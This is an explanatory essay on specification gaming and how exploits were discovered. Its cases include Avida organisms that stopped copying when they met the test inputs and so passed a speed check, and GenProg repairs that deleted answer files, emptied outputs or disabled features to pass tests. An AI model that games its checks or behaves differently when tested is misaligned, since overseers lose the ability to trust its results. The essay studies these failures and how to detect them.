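Mouret, Koos and Doncieux (2013), in *Crossing the Reality Gap*, proposed the transferability approach for working with an imperfect simulator. It adds a second score, learned from a small number of tests on the robot, that estimates how well the simulation of a particular behaviour matches reality. Evolution then favours behaviours that both score well and seem likely to transfer. If several wall-sliding agents had failed on the LoCoBot, a system like this might have steered the search away from similar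 agents without anyone knowing why they failed. The fault would have remained in the simulator for the next team.

### A known exploit that stayed on by default

After Kadian and colleagues published their diagnosis, researchers generally agreed that they should turn sliding off. But Habitat still had it on by default, so they had to remember to turn it off in every new project. In July 2025, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf reported in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* that the code for a well-regarded method had left sliding on.

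In image-goal navigation, the agent gets a photograph instead of a distance and direction, and has to find the place with that view. A method named FGPrompt had reached a 92 percent success rate with a small neural network that learned from reward alone. DEBiT, a much larger system whose visual part was first trained to work out how two pictures relate in space, had reached 94 percent. Weinzaepfel and Wolf had helped create DEBiT, so they had good reason to wonder how a much simpler system had nearly matched it.

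Monaci and colleagues checked the public code of six navigation projects. Five turned sliding off, while FGPrompt left it at the default. A file in FGPrompt's repository did turn sliding off, but nothing seemed to use it. Habitat projects can combine several configuration files, which makes the final settings hard to trace, so Monaci and colleagues also ran FGPrompt as its instructions recommended and confirmed that sliding was on.

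They then trained their own agents with FGPrompt's design and with DEBiT's, so that the conditions were the same for both. These are the success rates, in percent:

| Design | Trained and tested with sliding | Trained with sliding, tested without | Trained and tested without sliding |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGPrompt | 83.6 | 54.6 | 31.7 |
| DEBiT | 90.5 | 59.5 | 81.7 |

The two designs were only 7 points apart with sliding on, but when sliding was off in both training and testing, FGPrompt's design fell to 31.7 percent and the gap grew to 50 points. Monaci and colleagues concluded that the recent success of small networks trained only by reward was mostly due to this setting.

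The middle column shows how agents trained with sliding did when tested without it. They often got stuck and ran out of time far from the goal, as one would expect if they had learned to lean on walls. But for FGPrompt's design, training with sliding still gave better results in this test than training without it, and some extra training with sliding off raised the success rate further, to 65.7 percent. Monaci and colleagues think that an agent without sliding spends so much of its training stuck that it seldom gets near the goal, and so gets little practice at comparing what it sees with the photograph. Their tests of the agents' vision support this. Sliding has no direct connection with vision, yet the agent that trained with it was better at judging where a photograph had been taken from, so some of what it learned was real skill.

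In 2025, Monaci and colleagues could find the problem without a robot or a video, because the earlier diagnosis had told them which setting to search for in the code, `allow_sliding`. They don't explain whether FGPrompt's surprisingly good results prompted the search. If so, the results would have been a weak first sign of a problem, since a success rate of 92 percent was below the best in the field and a small network that does well is usually good news.

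*Image2Sim* (July 2026) describes a new navigation simulator that still lets an agent slide along an obstacle when it can't move forward. The paper calls this "physically plausible", which may be true for some robots, but it would be the same error for a robot like the LoCoBot, which stops when it touches a wall. In November 2026, *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* repeated the earlier warning about shortcuts through places where a robot can't go.

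## The evolved chip and the evolved radio

One way to avoid the reality gap is to score every candidate on the real device instead of in a simulator. Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex did this in the 1990s with a chip that software can rewire. After about 5,000 generations he had a circuit that did its task perfectly, and he learned how strange it was only when he took it apart. A few years later, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, also at Sussex, found that some high-scoring circuits that were supposed to generate a signal were picking one up from nearby computers.

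### A hundred cells and no clock

Thompson's chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells. Software sets what each cell computes and which of its four neighbours it takes signals from. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a 10 by 10 corner of a 64 by 64 grid. A string of 1,800 bits, 18 for each cell, described a complete circuit.

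The circuit received a square-wave tone of either 1 kHz or 10 kHz (1,000 or 10,000 cycles per second). It had to hold its output at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. A designer would normally time the waves with a clock, but Thompson didn't provide one, and many people thought the task was impossible. A signal crosses a cell in less than 5 nanoseconds, so even a chain of all 100 cells would delay it by less than 500 nanoseconds, while a single cycle of the faster tone lasts 100,000 nanoseconds.

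To score a circuit, the equipment played it five half-second bursts of each tone and added up the output voltage during each burst. The fitness was

fitness = 1/10 × |k₁ × (sum of the readings at 1 kHz) − k₂ × (sum of the readings at 10 kHz)|

Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ to block an early exploit. A square wave is high half the time whatever its frequency, so a circuit that merely copies its input to its output should get equal readings for both tones and score zero. In practice the readings differed slightly (by about 0.7 percent, judging by the constants), so copying earned a small score and evolution got stuck there. The constants cancel this difference. Thompson doesn't describe how he noticed the copying, but he kept an oscilloscope, which plots voltage against time, connected to the output throughout the main experiment. If he did the same in the earlier runs, he would have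 seen the input wave reproduced at the output.

With 50 circuits in each generation and five seconds per test, 5,000 generations take about two weeks. Thompson photographed the oscilloscope screen at various stages. The best circuit of generation 220 mostly copied its input. By generation 2,550, the circuits were producing waveforms that he thought would seem "utterly absurd" to a digital designer. The trace looked perfect by generation 3,500, but rare spikes continued until around generation 4,100.

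### Cells that led nowhere

Thompson then wanted to know which cells contributed to the circuit's behavior. He made a first map of the circuit by tracing every route a signal could take to the output, and found that about half of the cells and wires had no such route.

Thompson made a second map by experiment. A program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and measured the circuit's performance for longer than during evolution. If performance fell, the program released the cell; otherwise it left the clamp on and tried another. The program couldn't detect the loss from clamping any one of certain cells in one corner, though the combined loss was noticeable. To test these cells, he watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time, looking for occasional spikes.

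The search left a working core of 32 cells. Surprisingly, the second map included a few cells that the first had excluded. Their outputs weren't connected to the rest of the circuit, yet clamping them made the circuit perform worse.

Later accounts made this more dramatic. Davidson (1997), in *Creatures from primordial silicon*, wrote that the circuit stopped working when Thompson disconnected five such cells. Lehman and colleagues wrote that he disabled everything outside the main circuit, expecting no effect, and performance fell. Thompson's paper describes no such moment. Clamping one of the unconnected cells in the corner only added stray pulses or a short delay. One other cell mattered a great deal, but two working signals passed through it, so it was less isolated than the popular story suggests.

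Thompson suspected that the cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. He and Layzell later worked out that the cells all lay on or next to the path of timing-critical signals, and that interfering with the cells probably changed the signals' delays.

The circuit's way of measuring time was harder to explain. When the input went high, every loop in the circuit settled within about 20 nanoseconds and then seemed to do nothing until the input fell, 50,000 or 500,000 nanoseconds later depending on the tone. The output was correct within 200 nanoseconds of the fall. Thompson and Layzell checked the power consumption and built a detector for very short pulses, but found no activity during the wait. A software simulation of the circuit failed to do the task, and so did a copy built from separate chips. Their best guess was that a tiny unintended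 store of charge somewhere on the chip slowly filled or emptied, but they couldn't confirm it.

### A light bulb and an open window

The circuit had no time reference except the physical behaviour of its parts, which changes with temperature. During evolution the chip had stayed within 5 degrees of 31°C, and in that range the circuit worked perfectly, with a margin between the two tones. Thompson also tested it outside that range, heating the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooling it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. The circuit got slightly worse but kept working. When it was hot, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts for a small fraction of the time, and when it was cold, the output for the 1 kHz tone sometimes jumped to 5 volts.

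The evolved circuit also depended on its exact place on the chip. When Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region, the fitness of the best circuit fell by about 7 percent. Another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. Performance also fell in a later test on a second chip of the same model.

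Chips of the same model differ measurably. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, loaded one hand-made design onto four modern FPGAs, and it ran at frequencies from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of about 6 percent. A digital design keeps such differences from affecting its output by using a clock slow enough for every part to settle between ticks, but Thompson's circuit had no such clock, so the differences could change its behavior.

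### An oscillator that was a radio

Layzell wanted to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular repeating signal, with a frequency of exactly 25 kHz. Engineers usually set the frequency with a capacitor, but he wanted to do without one. He built a board of programmable switches that could connect ten transistors in almost any way. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes the results.

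Ten transistors are very unlikely to oscillate by chance, so at first no circuit earned anything that evolution could build on. Layzell therefore rewarded any strong output, even noise, and added a bonus for the right frequency:

fitness = a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|)

Here a is the size of the output signal, f is its average frequency, k is a constant and f_target is 25 kHz. The ratio of the lowest measured frequency to the highest is 1 for a perfectly steady signal. If a circuit's f was 60 Hz or less, its score was only a. This was a precaution against circuits that simply picked up the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity. But the formula had no protection against outside signals at higher frequencies.

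Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, with a frequency within 1 percent of the target and a signal of at least 100 millivolts. The first sign of a problem came when the researchers looked at some other high-fitness circuits on an oscilloscope and saw signals of only 10 to 50 millivolts, with rapidly fluctuating frequencies. The fitness measurement did not detect this instability because it took 20 samples over 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at 25 kHz, so a signal that stayed steady that long could score well.

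The press made the circuit's output sound better than it was. In *Radio emerges from the electronic soup*, Graham-Rowe (2002) reported that the circuit produced an oscillating signal and that Bird and Layzell found the radio when they "looked more closely". By Bird and Layzell's own account, only the fitness score looked right. Their standard for success was stricter than the fitness function, and a 50-millivolt signal could not have met it.

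Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuits were amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory. They don't explain how they traced the waves to the computers, and they don't mention the obvious test of switching the computers off. Their evidence for how the circuits received the waves is more detailed. A radio needs an aerial and an input that draws almost no current. According to Graham-Rowe, exhaustive testing showed that a long metal track on the circuit board was the aerial. The track led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. When someone held a hand near many of the circuits that weren't oscillating, the output voltage rose and stayed up, and it fell again if the person was earthed. This sensitivity confirmed that the input drew almost no current.

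Even some of the real oscillators depended on their surroundings. A few stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. Once reloaded, they worked whether the iron was on or off, but only if the switches were set in the original order. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while the oscilloscope was connected, because it gave them a path to 0 volts. Layzell confirmed this with a simulation in which a circuit worked with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope.

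### Whether the chip gamed its task

*Specification Gaming Examples* includes both circuits, but Lehman and colleagues classify Thompson's as a legitimate solution that exceeded expectations. They seem to be right, because Thompson intended evolution to use the physical quirks of the silicon. He told Davidson that he wanted to "let evolution break out of the constraints that humans have", and he had left out the clock and the usual design rules for that reason.

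Thompson wanted circuits that would work elsewhere, but he treated this as the next problem to solve. He wrote of the temperature range that "no more could reasonably be expected". He planned to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only portable circuits would score well. Whitley and colleagues report that he later built such a set-up, which he called the Evolvatron. If a manufacturer had used Thompson's original fitness function to find one design for thousands of chips, it would have had good reason to call the same circuit specification gaming.

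The radio is a clearer case because Layzell wanted a circuit that generated its own signal, and this one would have been useless in a room without computers. He and Bird were still pleased with it. Layzell described his reaction as "a mixture of respect and humor" in Salon's *When machines breed* (2004), and their paper presents the radio as a rare example of a device that developed its own sensor. They knew of only one earlier example, which Bird and Di Paolo recount in *Gordon Pask and His Maverick Machines* (2008). In the 1950s, the British researcher Gordon Pask grew metal threads in a dish of solution and rewarded them with extra current until they responded to sound. Unlike Layzell, who hadn't asked for a radio, Pask wanted the sensor he got.

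### Examining a device that works

A video wouldn't have helped in either case, because nothing on a circuit board moves. An oscilloscope was enough to raise suspicion about the radio, at least for someone who knew how steady the signal should be. Thompson's chip produced exactly the oscilloscope trace he had hoped for, and he found the odd cells because he wanted to understand how the circuit worked.

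Chips like Thompson's soon went off the market, which held up research of this kind for years. It has since resumed, and *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* reports a 2022 replication of the tone experiment. Whitley and colleagues evolved a circuit to produce a set number of pulses per second. The score depended only on how many times the voltage rose past 2 volts in one second, not on how evenly the pulses were spaced, and the best circuit reached the maximum. An oscilloscope showed that its pulses were irregularly spaced, and in further measurements the frequency was off by as much as 100 Hz.

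Jason Lohn, who led a NASA group working on evolved hardware, told Salon that some engineers are happy with a black box that does its job, while others need to know what is inside. Davidson reports that Inman Harvey, Thompson's colleague at Sussex, and Pierre Marchal, a Swiss researcher, thought a chip's inner workings wouldn't matter if it passed exhaustive tests under all the likely conditions.

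This is a reasonable standard, and sometimes there is no alternative. Bird and Layzell never fully understood how their real oscillators worked, even after probing them and trying to simulate them. Swapping the transistors for supposedly identical ones changed the frequency by up to 30 percent. But testers can vary only the conditions they think of, which would include temperature and supply voltage but probably not a soldering iron on the next workbench.

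## Digital organisms that played dead and networks that ignored their inputs

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, wanted to stop a population of self-copying programs from getting faster, so he tested each new mutant and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The population sped up anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the numbers he used in every test.

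### A copying rate that couldn't rise

Ofria's programs ran in Avida, software for studying evolution. *Digital Evolution* (O'Neill, 2003) describes how Avida's "digital organisms" copy themselves, sometimes with mutations, and earn extra processor time by doing calculations. The extra time lets an organism run its code and copy itself faster, so its descendants crowd out the others without anyone having to write a fitness function.

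In Avida, an organism that copies itself slowly can outcompete a faster one when mutations are frequent, if mutations do less harm to its offspring. Caltech described this trade-off when it announced research by Ofria and others, who called it "survival of the flattest". To study this robustness separately, Ofria had to keep copying speed from improving. Each time a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in an isolated test environment, and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

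If the test worked, the result was certain. Write r₀ for the first organism's copying rate, r₁ for the rate of its mutant offspring, and so on down any line of descent. Every surviving mutant is at most as fast as its parent, so

r₀ ≥ r₁ ≥ r₂ ≥ …

and no descendant can ever be faster than the first organism.

According to Lehman and colleagues, Ofria among them, copying rates stayed level at first and then started to rise. The rise was the first sign that the test wasn't working, and it nearly confirmed this, because a working test would have made it impossible. But Ofria couldn't tell from the rise what was wrong. Chris Adami, who created Avida, told O'Neill that in its early days his team would leave the system running overnight and find "weird things" in the morning because a bug had sent evolution off course. So Ofria had good reason to suspect the software before the organisms. The science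 magazine Discover (2005), which interviewed him, reported that he took a while to work out what had happened.

### How to pass a test by doing nothing

Ofria eventually realised that he was giving the organisms the same numbers in every test. Organisms that stopped copying when they received those numbers passed easily, then copied at full speed in the main population. In Discover's earlier account, the organisms stopped processing numbers instead, so they would have lost their extra processor time but might still have copied themselves. Either behaviour would get a fast organism through the test. Neither account describes how he traced the problem to the inputs.

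The organisms didn't need to understand that they were being tested. Suppose one mutation makes an organism perform a calculation, and therefore copy itself faster, no matter what number it receives. The test deletes this mutant. Another mutation has the same effect except when the number is 15. If the test always uses 15, this mutant looks no faster than its parent and survives. Because the test deleted only the first kind of mutant, the second kind took over the population.

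Ofria next gave the test environment the same random mix of numbers as the main one. This helped, but copying rates still rose, because organisms now did the profitable calculations only some of the time. An organism that did a calculation half the time had a 50 percent chance of not doing it during the test. (The random numbers may have made this possible, since a program can behave unpredictably by calculating only when it receives an even number, for example.)

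A 50 percent chance of deletion sounds like a heavy price, but an organism paid it only once. The system tested mutants, so exact copies of a mutant that had slipped through didn't face the test again. Suppose that ordinary organisms double in number every hour and that the calculation doubles an organism's speed. An organism that calculates half the time then copies 1.5 times as fast as the others. If the test deletes half of these mutants at the start, their number relative to an equally large group of ordinary organisms after t hours is

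½ × 2^(1.5t) / 2^t = ½ × 2^(0.5t)

After two hours the mutants have made up their losses, and after ten there are 16 times as many of them.

The fix that worked tracked copying rates along each line of descent and deleted, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. It apparently measured organisms in the main population, so there would have been no separate test for them to detect or pass by luck.

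It isn't clear which research project the story came from. *Specification Gaming Examples* cites a 2001 paper on high mutation rates as the original source, but Discover wrote in 2005 that the experiment had taken place "not long ago". Between those dates, Ofria's colleague Richard Lenski told O'Neill about testing every mutation before allowing it into a population, to find out how much neutral and harmful mutations matter for long-term adaptation. The exploit may have come from that later work.

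Ofria's discovery depended almost entirely on his prediction. Someone who saw only the final copying rate would probably have called the experiment a success, because Avida's organisms normally get faster. Avida's users also had no video to watch, only columns of numbers, in which a mutant playing dead in the test would have looked like any other mutant that a harmful mutation had stopped from copying.

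The rise in copying rates contradicted the rule Ofria had built into the experiment. When another result surprised him, he had only earlier results to compare it with, and better results can be real. In an earlier experiment, 23 of 50 populations had evolved a difficult operation called "equals", which compares two binary numbers digit by digit. When Ofria repeated that experiment with a limited supply of numbers to process, every population evolved the operation, in a fifth of the time. He told Discover that the result "floored" him and that he checked it in many ways, but he didn't report a fault. He thought the limited supply had helped by letting several species evolve together.

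### Poison detectors with almost no connections

Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune were similarly surprised when they evolved neural networks to learn which foods were poisonous. Lehman and colleagues report that some of the best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of the information about the food. They compare this to a blind person identifying poisonous mushrooms by colour.

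The experiment was about catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes the final design. A simulated organism lives through three summers and three winters of five days each. Each season has four kinds of food, two nutritious and two poisonous, and the organism meets each once a day. Eight of its network's inputs signal which food is present, and two more signal reward or punishment after it eats. The network's single output determines whether the organism eats.

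The researchers chose at random which foods were poisonous, so that evolution couldn't build the answers into the networks. But in an early version, food and poison always alternated. The networks learned to do the opposite of whatever had last brought a reward, which requires no information about the food.

One such rule is to eat unless the previous item brought a reward. An organism that starts with a nutritious item eats it, skips the poison that follows, gets no reward from the skipped item, and so eats the next one. If the first item is poisonous, the organism eats it but makes no further mistakes.

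The rule's score shows how well this works. In the published experiment, eating everything or nothing scored 0.5, and perfect choices scored 1. An organism met 120 items in its lifetime, 60 of them nutritious, so the score can be written as

score = ½ + (nutritious items eaten − poisonous items eaten) / 120

If the early version used the same lifetimes and scoring, three strategies would have scored as follows. The last column averages over every order in which an organism might meet two nutritious and two poisonous items in a day.

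| Strategy | Food and poison alternate | Random order each day |
|---|---|---|
| Eat everything | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Taste each kind once, then remember | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Eat unless the previous item brought a reward | 0.99 or 1 | 0.54 |

The exploit scores higher than actual learning here, because a learner has to eat each of the four poisons once to identify it. Someone who saw only the scores would have concluded that the network was an excellent learner, and the difference between 0.97 and 0.99 would hardly have made them suspicious.

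The networks' structure revealed the exploit. Ellefsen and colleagues had reason to examine that structure because they wanted to know whether networks divided into separate modules forget less. Their published results include wiring diagrams of the best network from every run. They encouraged modules by penalising connections, so a small number of connections wasn't suspicious in itself. With the penalty, the typical network in the final experiment had about 35 of a possible 150 connections.

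The networks looked suspicious because they lacked connections from food inputs, and a network can't respond to a food whose input doesn't connect to anything. (In Thompson's physical chip, unconnected cells could still affect the result, but this can't happen in a simulated network.) The missing connections were the first sign of a problem and ruled out the intended kind of learning, but they didn't explain the good scores. The researchers needed a closer analysis to find the alternating order. They fixed the problem by presenting the items in random order, which makes the simple rule above little better than eating everything.

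*Specification Gaming Examples* describes the networks as ignoring "input images", but in the published design each food was a signal on one input. An animation of the results would have been misleading, because the creature would have eaten good mushrooms and left poisonous ones as if it could tell them apart. An attentive viewer might have noticed the alternation, but the food really did alternate, so following that pattern led to the right choices.

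### Pinball without flippers

The mushroom networks resemble Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand questions in human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans relied on subtle facial expressions and couldn't answer when he didn't see the questioner's face. Machine learning researchers now use his name for systems that solve a task by using unintended cues.

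In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) looked for such behaviour by examining what networks based their decisions on. One agent they studied played the Atari game Video Pinball from the screen's pixels and scored better than people.

Pinball players normally use flippers at the bottom of the table to knock the ball back up. They can also nudge the table, but nudging too hard or too often registers a "tilt" and incurs a penalty. The agent steered the ball by nudging alone and stayed just within the tilt limit. It first sent the ball four times through a passage at the top right, which earned an extra ball. Then it moved the ball to a similar passage at the top left and kept it going back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely.

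To see what the agent relied on, the researchers made heatmaps. The network predicts a future score for each possible button press, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction. The heatmap method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts with that prediction and divides it among the units that contributed to it, then repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The relevance of unit i is

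Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j in the next layer. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 8 and received contributions of 3 and 1, the units that sent them get 6 and 2. For most layers of the Atari networks, the researchers counted only positive contributions. Bright areas on the finished heatmap mark the pixels that received the most relevance.

### What the heatmaps added

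Lapuschkin and colleagues give two accounts of how they examined the Pinball agent. In the main text, they first saw that after long training the heatmaps concentrated on a few pixels around high-scoring switches and no longer highlighted the flippers, and they then inspected the games in which this happened. In the appendix, they start with the agent's surprising play and then use heatmaps to analyse it. They could therefore have first noticed the behaviour either in a heatmap or by watching a game.

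Judged by its score alone, the agent would have looked like a superb pinball player, but an ordinary video would probably have made a viewer curious, because the ball keeps crossing the same switch and the flippers do nothing useful. It is less clear whether the strategy counts as a failure, since nudging is part of pinball. The researchers considered it acceptable in an Atari game, though they expected a real machine to tilt.

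They argue that one game with a heatmap is enough to show that the agent ignores the flippers, while a viewer without heatmaps would have to watch many more games. This is plausible, partly because the agent chose a random action 10 percent of the time, so the flippers presumably moved now and then, and a viewer could have mistaken this for poor timing. But the researchers could also have counted button presses. If the agent had used the flippers no more often than expected by chance, the count would have shown that the flippers played no part in its strategy.

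The heatmaps were more helpful for working out what the agent was tracking. While the agent was earning the extra ball, they highlighted small icons at the bottom of the screen that changed each time the ball went through the passage. After the fourth time, the highlighting moved from the icons to the passage on the left. This suggests that the agent used the icons to tell when to change sides, which a count of button presses could not have shown.

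But heatmaps can mislead too. *When Explanations Lie* (2019) criticises a family of methods that includes the rule used for the Atari agents. Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix, and with this rule the product of the matrices gets closer and closer to one of rank 1, which has the form uvᵀ. If r is the relevance at the start, the result is

(uvᵀ)r = u(v · r)

The bracketed term on the right is a single number, so the heatmap always has the pattern u and only its brightness changes. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) tries to explain why such maps can reliably show which parts of a picture matter, yet hardly change when someone randomises the network's parameters. Such a map could look sensible while revealing little about what the network had learned.

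This objection is weaker for the Atari agents, whose networks had only five layers. Lapuschkin and colleagues also have evidence from Breakout that their heatmaps responded to learning. They saved 200 versions of a network during training and gave each one the same recorded scenes. The relevance shifted first to the ball, then to the paddle, and later to the tunnels that the agent dug through the bricks. Since the scenes were the same, the changes must have come from the network. Sensitivity analysis, another popular method the researchers tried, didn't register the tunnels at all, so a team that had chosen it would have missed the change in strategy.

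Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use such maps to explain game-playing agents and found the explanations often subjective and impossible to refute. They recommend treating a map as a source of hypotheses and testing those hypotheses by changing the game. In Pinball, for example, erasing the flippers from the picture the agent receives should not affect its play if it ignores them, while freezing the icons at the bottom should disrupt its play if it uses them to count.

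### A label on the horse pictures

Lapuschkin and colleagues did run this kind of test on an image classifier, a system that names what is in a photograph. Its heatmaps for horses were brightest in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a label naming their source. Cutting the label out made the classifier much less confident that the picture showed a horse, and pasting one onto a picture of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

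The labels were visible to anyone, but researchers had used this collection of 9,963 photographs for almost a decade without noticing the connection. A second classifier with similarly good scores relied on the horse and its rider. In this case the heatmap clearly revealed the first classifier's problem, and the altered pictures then confirmed it. The researchers needed only to expect that a classifier should recognise a horse from the horse itself.

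People can miss an exploit when they have to look through thousands of heatmaps, so the researchers wrote a program that groups heatmaps with similar patterns. Among the aeroplane pictures, it found a group in which the second classifier was relying on borders that software had added to make the photographs square. Around aeroplanes, these borders were usually plain blue, like the sky. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye and missed the classifier's reliance on borders. The program could find the group without anyone predicting what an aeroplane classifier should look at, but a person still had to recognise that the borders weren't part of the aeroplane.

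## Repaired programs that passed their tests without being repaired

An exploit in a program can go unnoticed for years, even though anyone who knows the programming language can read the code. A 2012 paper reported that GenProg, a system that uses artificial evolution to fix faulty programs, had repaired 55 of 105 bugs in widely used software. Another team checked the repairs in 2015 and found correct ones for only two of the bugs.

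### How GenProg evolves a repair

GenProg starts with a C program and a set of tests, each of which runs the program and checks the result. The program passes most tests but fails at least one, which exposes the bug. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, describes the 2012 version. Each candidate is a patch, a short list of edits to the program. An edit can delete a statement, insert a copy of one from elsewhere in the program, or replace one statement with a copy of another. GenProg never writes new code, because its creators expected most programs to already contain the code needed to fix them.

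A patch's fitness depends only on the tests:

fitness = (ordinary tests passed) + 2 × (bug-exposing tests passed)

To save time, GenProg first tries each patch on a tenth of the ordinary tests, then runs the full set on the most promising ones. A population of 40 patches evolves for up to ten generations, and the search stops when a patch passes every test.

Suppose a program has 100 ordinary tests and one test that exposes a bug. The unrepaired program scores 100. A proper repair scores 102, but so does any other patch that passes all 101 tests.

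When GenProg chooses where to edit, it is ten times as likely to pick a statement that runs only in the failing test as one that also runs in ordinary tests. This is sensible because the bug is probably there, but it also steers the search towards code that GenProg can delete without penalty, since removing a statement that no ordinary test runs can't make an ordinary test fail.

Le Goues and her colleagues tried GenProg on eight programs with a total of 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. It produced 55 repairs, which cost an average of $7.32 each in rented computing time. The work won a bronze award at the 2012 Humies, a contest for evolved results that rival human work, according to SIGEVO's *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair* (2014).

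### An empty list, a long sleep and missing answers

GenProg's creators knew that it could exploit weak tests. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013), a talk by one of them, compared automated repair to a whiny child who gets into the bathtub but doesn't wash, because nobody mentioned washing. In an early experiment, GenProg had to repair a small web server that attackers could take over through POST requests, which browsers use to send data such as a filled-in form. The five tests covered requests such as fetching the front page. GenProg removed the server's ability to handle POST requests. After the team added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

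When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked that the output was in order, meaning that

x₁ ≤ x₂ ≤ … ≤ xₙ

GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. This passed because the tests checked only that the output was in order, and an empty list has no items out of order. The tests also needed to check that the output contained the same items as the input. Without that check, a program that always printed "1, 2, 3" would have passed too.

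Weimer doesn't explain how anyone noticed the empty lists, and neither do Lehman and colleagues, who retell the story. It can't have been hard, since anyone who ran the program on a few numbers would have seen it return an empty list. But the scores gave no reason to run it, because a properly repaired program would also have passed every test.

In another project, the team limited each candidate's processor time to stop programs stuck in an endless loop. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses almost no processor time, so it never reached the limit. A limit on elapsed time would have caught it. The published accounts again omit how the team found out, though a run that never finished would have been an obvious clue. They also omit the sleeping programs' scores, so we can't tell whether sleeping helped a program pass its tests or only kept it from being stopped.

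Weimer also reports that some candidate programs sent the developers so many emails that Amazon, whose computers the team was renting, warned the team that it looked like a spammer. This was an accident rather than an exploit, since nothing suggests that the emails raised a program's score. But it shows that people can notice a program's side effects even when nothing about its score stands out.

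The third exploit has the best record of its discovery. The tests compared a program's output with the correct answers, which the team kept in text files. According to Lehman and colleagues, including Weimer, many perfect solutions suddenly appeared after several generations. This was the first signal, and like the scores of Feldt's aircraft brakes it was too good too soon. The researchers inspected the programs by hand and saw that they were still broken, which confirmed the problem. The diagnosis was that one program had deleted the files of correct answers. With nothing to compare against, the test gave full marks to that program and to all the others. (The comparison may have counted differences, and found none when a file was missing.)

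The exploit was conspicuous because the candidates shared one set of answer files. When one program deleted them, many candidates suddenly scored perfectly. If each had run with its own copy, only the program that deleted its answers would have scored perfectly, and that would have looked like a successful repair. *Specification Gaming Examples* doesn't mention the sudden rise in perfect scores, so it gives no clue to how the researchers discovered the exploit. Neither of the list's two GenProg entries has a video or image.

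### Checking the published repairs

GenProg's creators had put their patches and testing software online. For *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues downloaded both, applied each patch and ran the patched program on the inputs from the original tests. They called a patch plausible if every output was correct, then studied each plausible patch to see whether it fixed the bug. They did the same for two related systems, RSRepair, which replaces evolution with random search, and AE, which searches in a fixed order.

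| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches checked | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Plausible patches that only removed functionality | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Bugs with a correct patch | 2 of 105 | 2 of 24 | 3 of 105 |

About three quarters of GenProg's patches therefore failed on the inputs that were supposed to validate them. Of the 110 patches that passed, nearly all did so by disabling part of the program, and 105 were incorrect. Removing code isn't always wrong, though. For one of the two bugs that GenProg fixed, the human developers had also just deleted a faulty condition.

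For every plausible but incorrect GenProg patch, Qi and his colleagues wrote a new test that the patched program failed and the developers' own version passed. This makes the evidence unusually firm, since judging whether a patch is correct can be a matter of opinion. They also found that 36 of the 105 "bugs" were deliberate changes to what a program did rather than errors that needed repair.

### How a crash counted as a pass

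The 304 implausible patches all came from two programs. One was libtiff, a set of tools for handling image files. Of its 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that the tool finished with exit code 0, which means it ended normally, and did not check the image. GenProg got 137 of its 155 libtiff patches accepted this way. The libtiff developers had apparently written these scripts themselves, and the scripts may have been good enough for people who were trying to write correct code.

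The other program was the PHP interpreter, which runs programs written in PHP. The script that ran the interpreter's tests was also written in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched version. A patch could therefore damage the script that was testing it. In some cases, a test failed but the damaged script still finished with exit code 0.

In others, the script crashed and GenProg misread the crash. When a program ends, the operating system returns a number that combines two facts. The lowest eight binary digits record a crash, and the next eight hold the exit code. GenProg dropped the lowest eight, which is the same as dividing by 256 and rounding down, and accepted the patch if the result was zero. With typical values, it works like this:

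| How the test script ended | Number returned | After dropping eight digits | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally, test passed | 0 | 0 | Pass |
| Normally, test failed | 256 | 1 | Fail |
| Crashed with a memory error | 11 | 0 | Pass |

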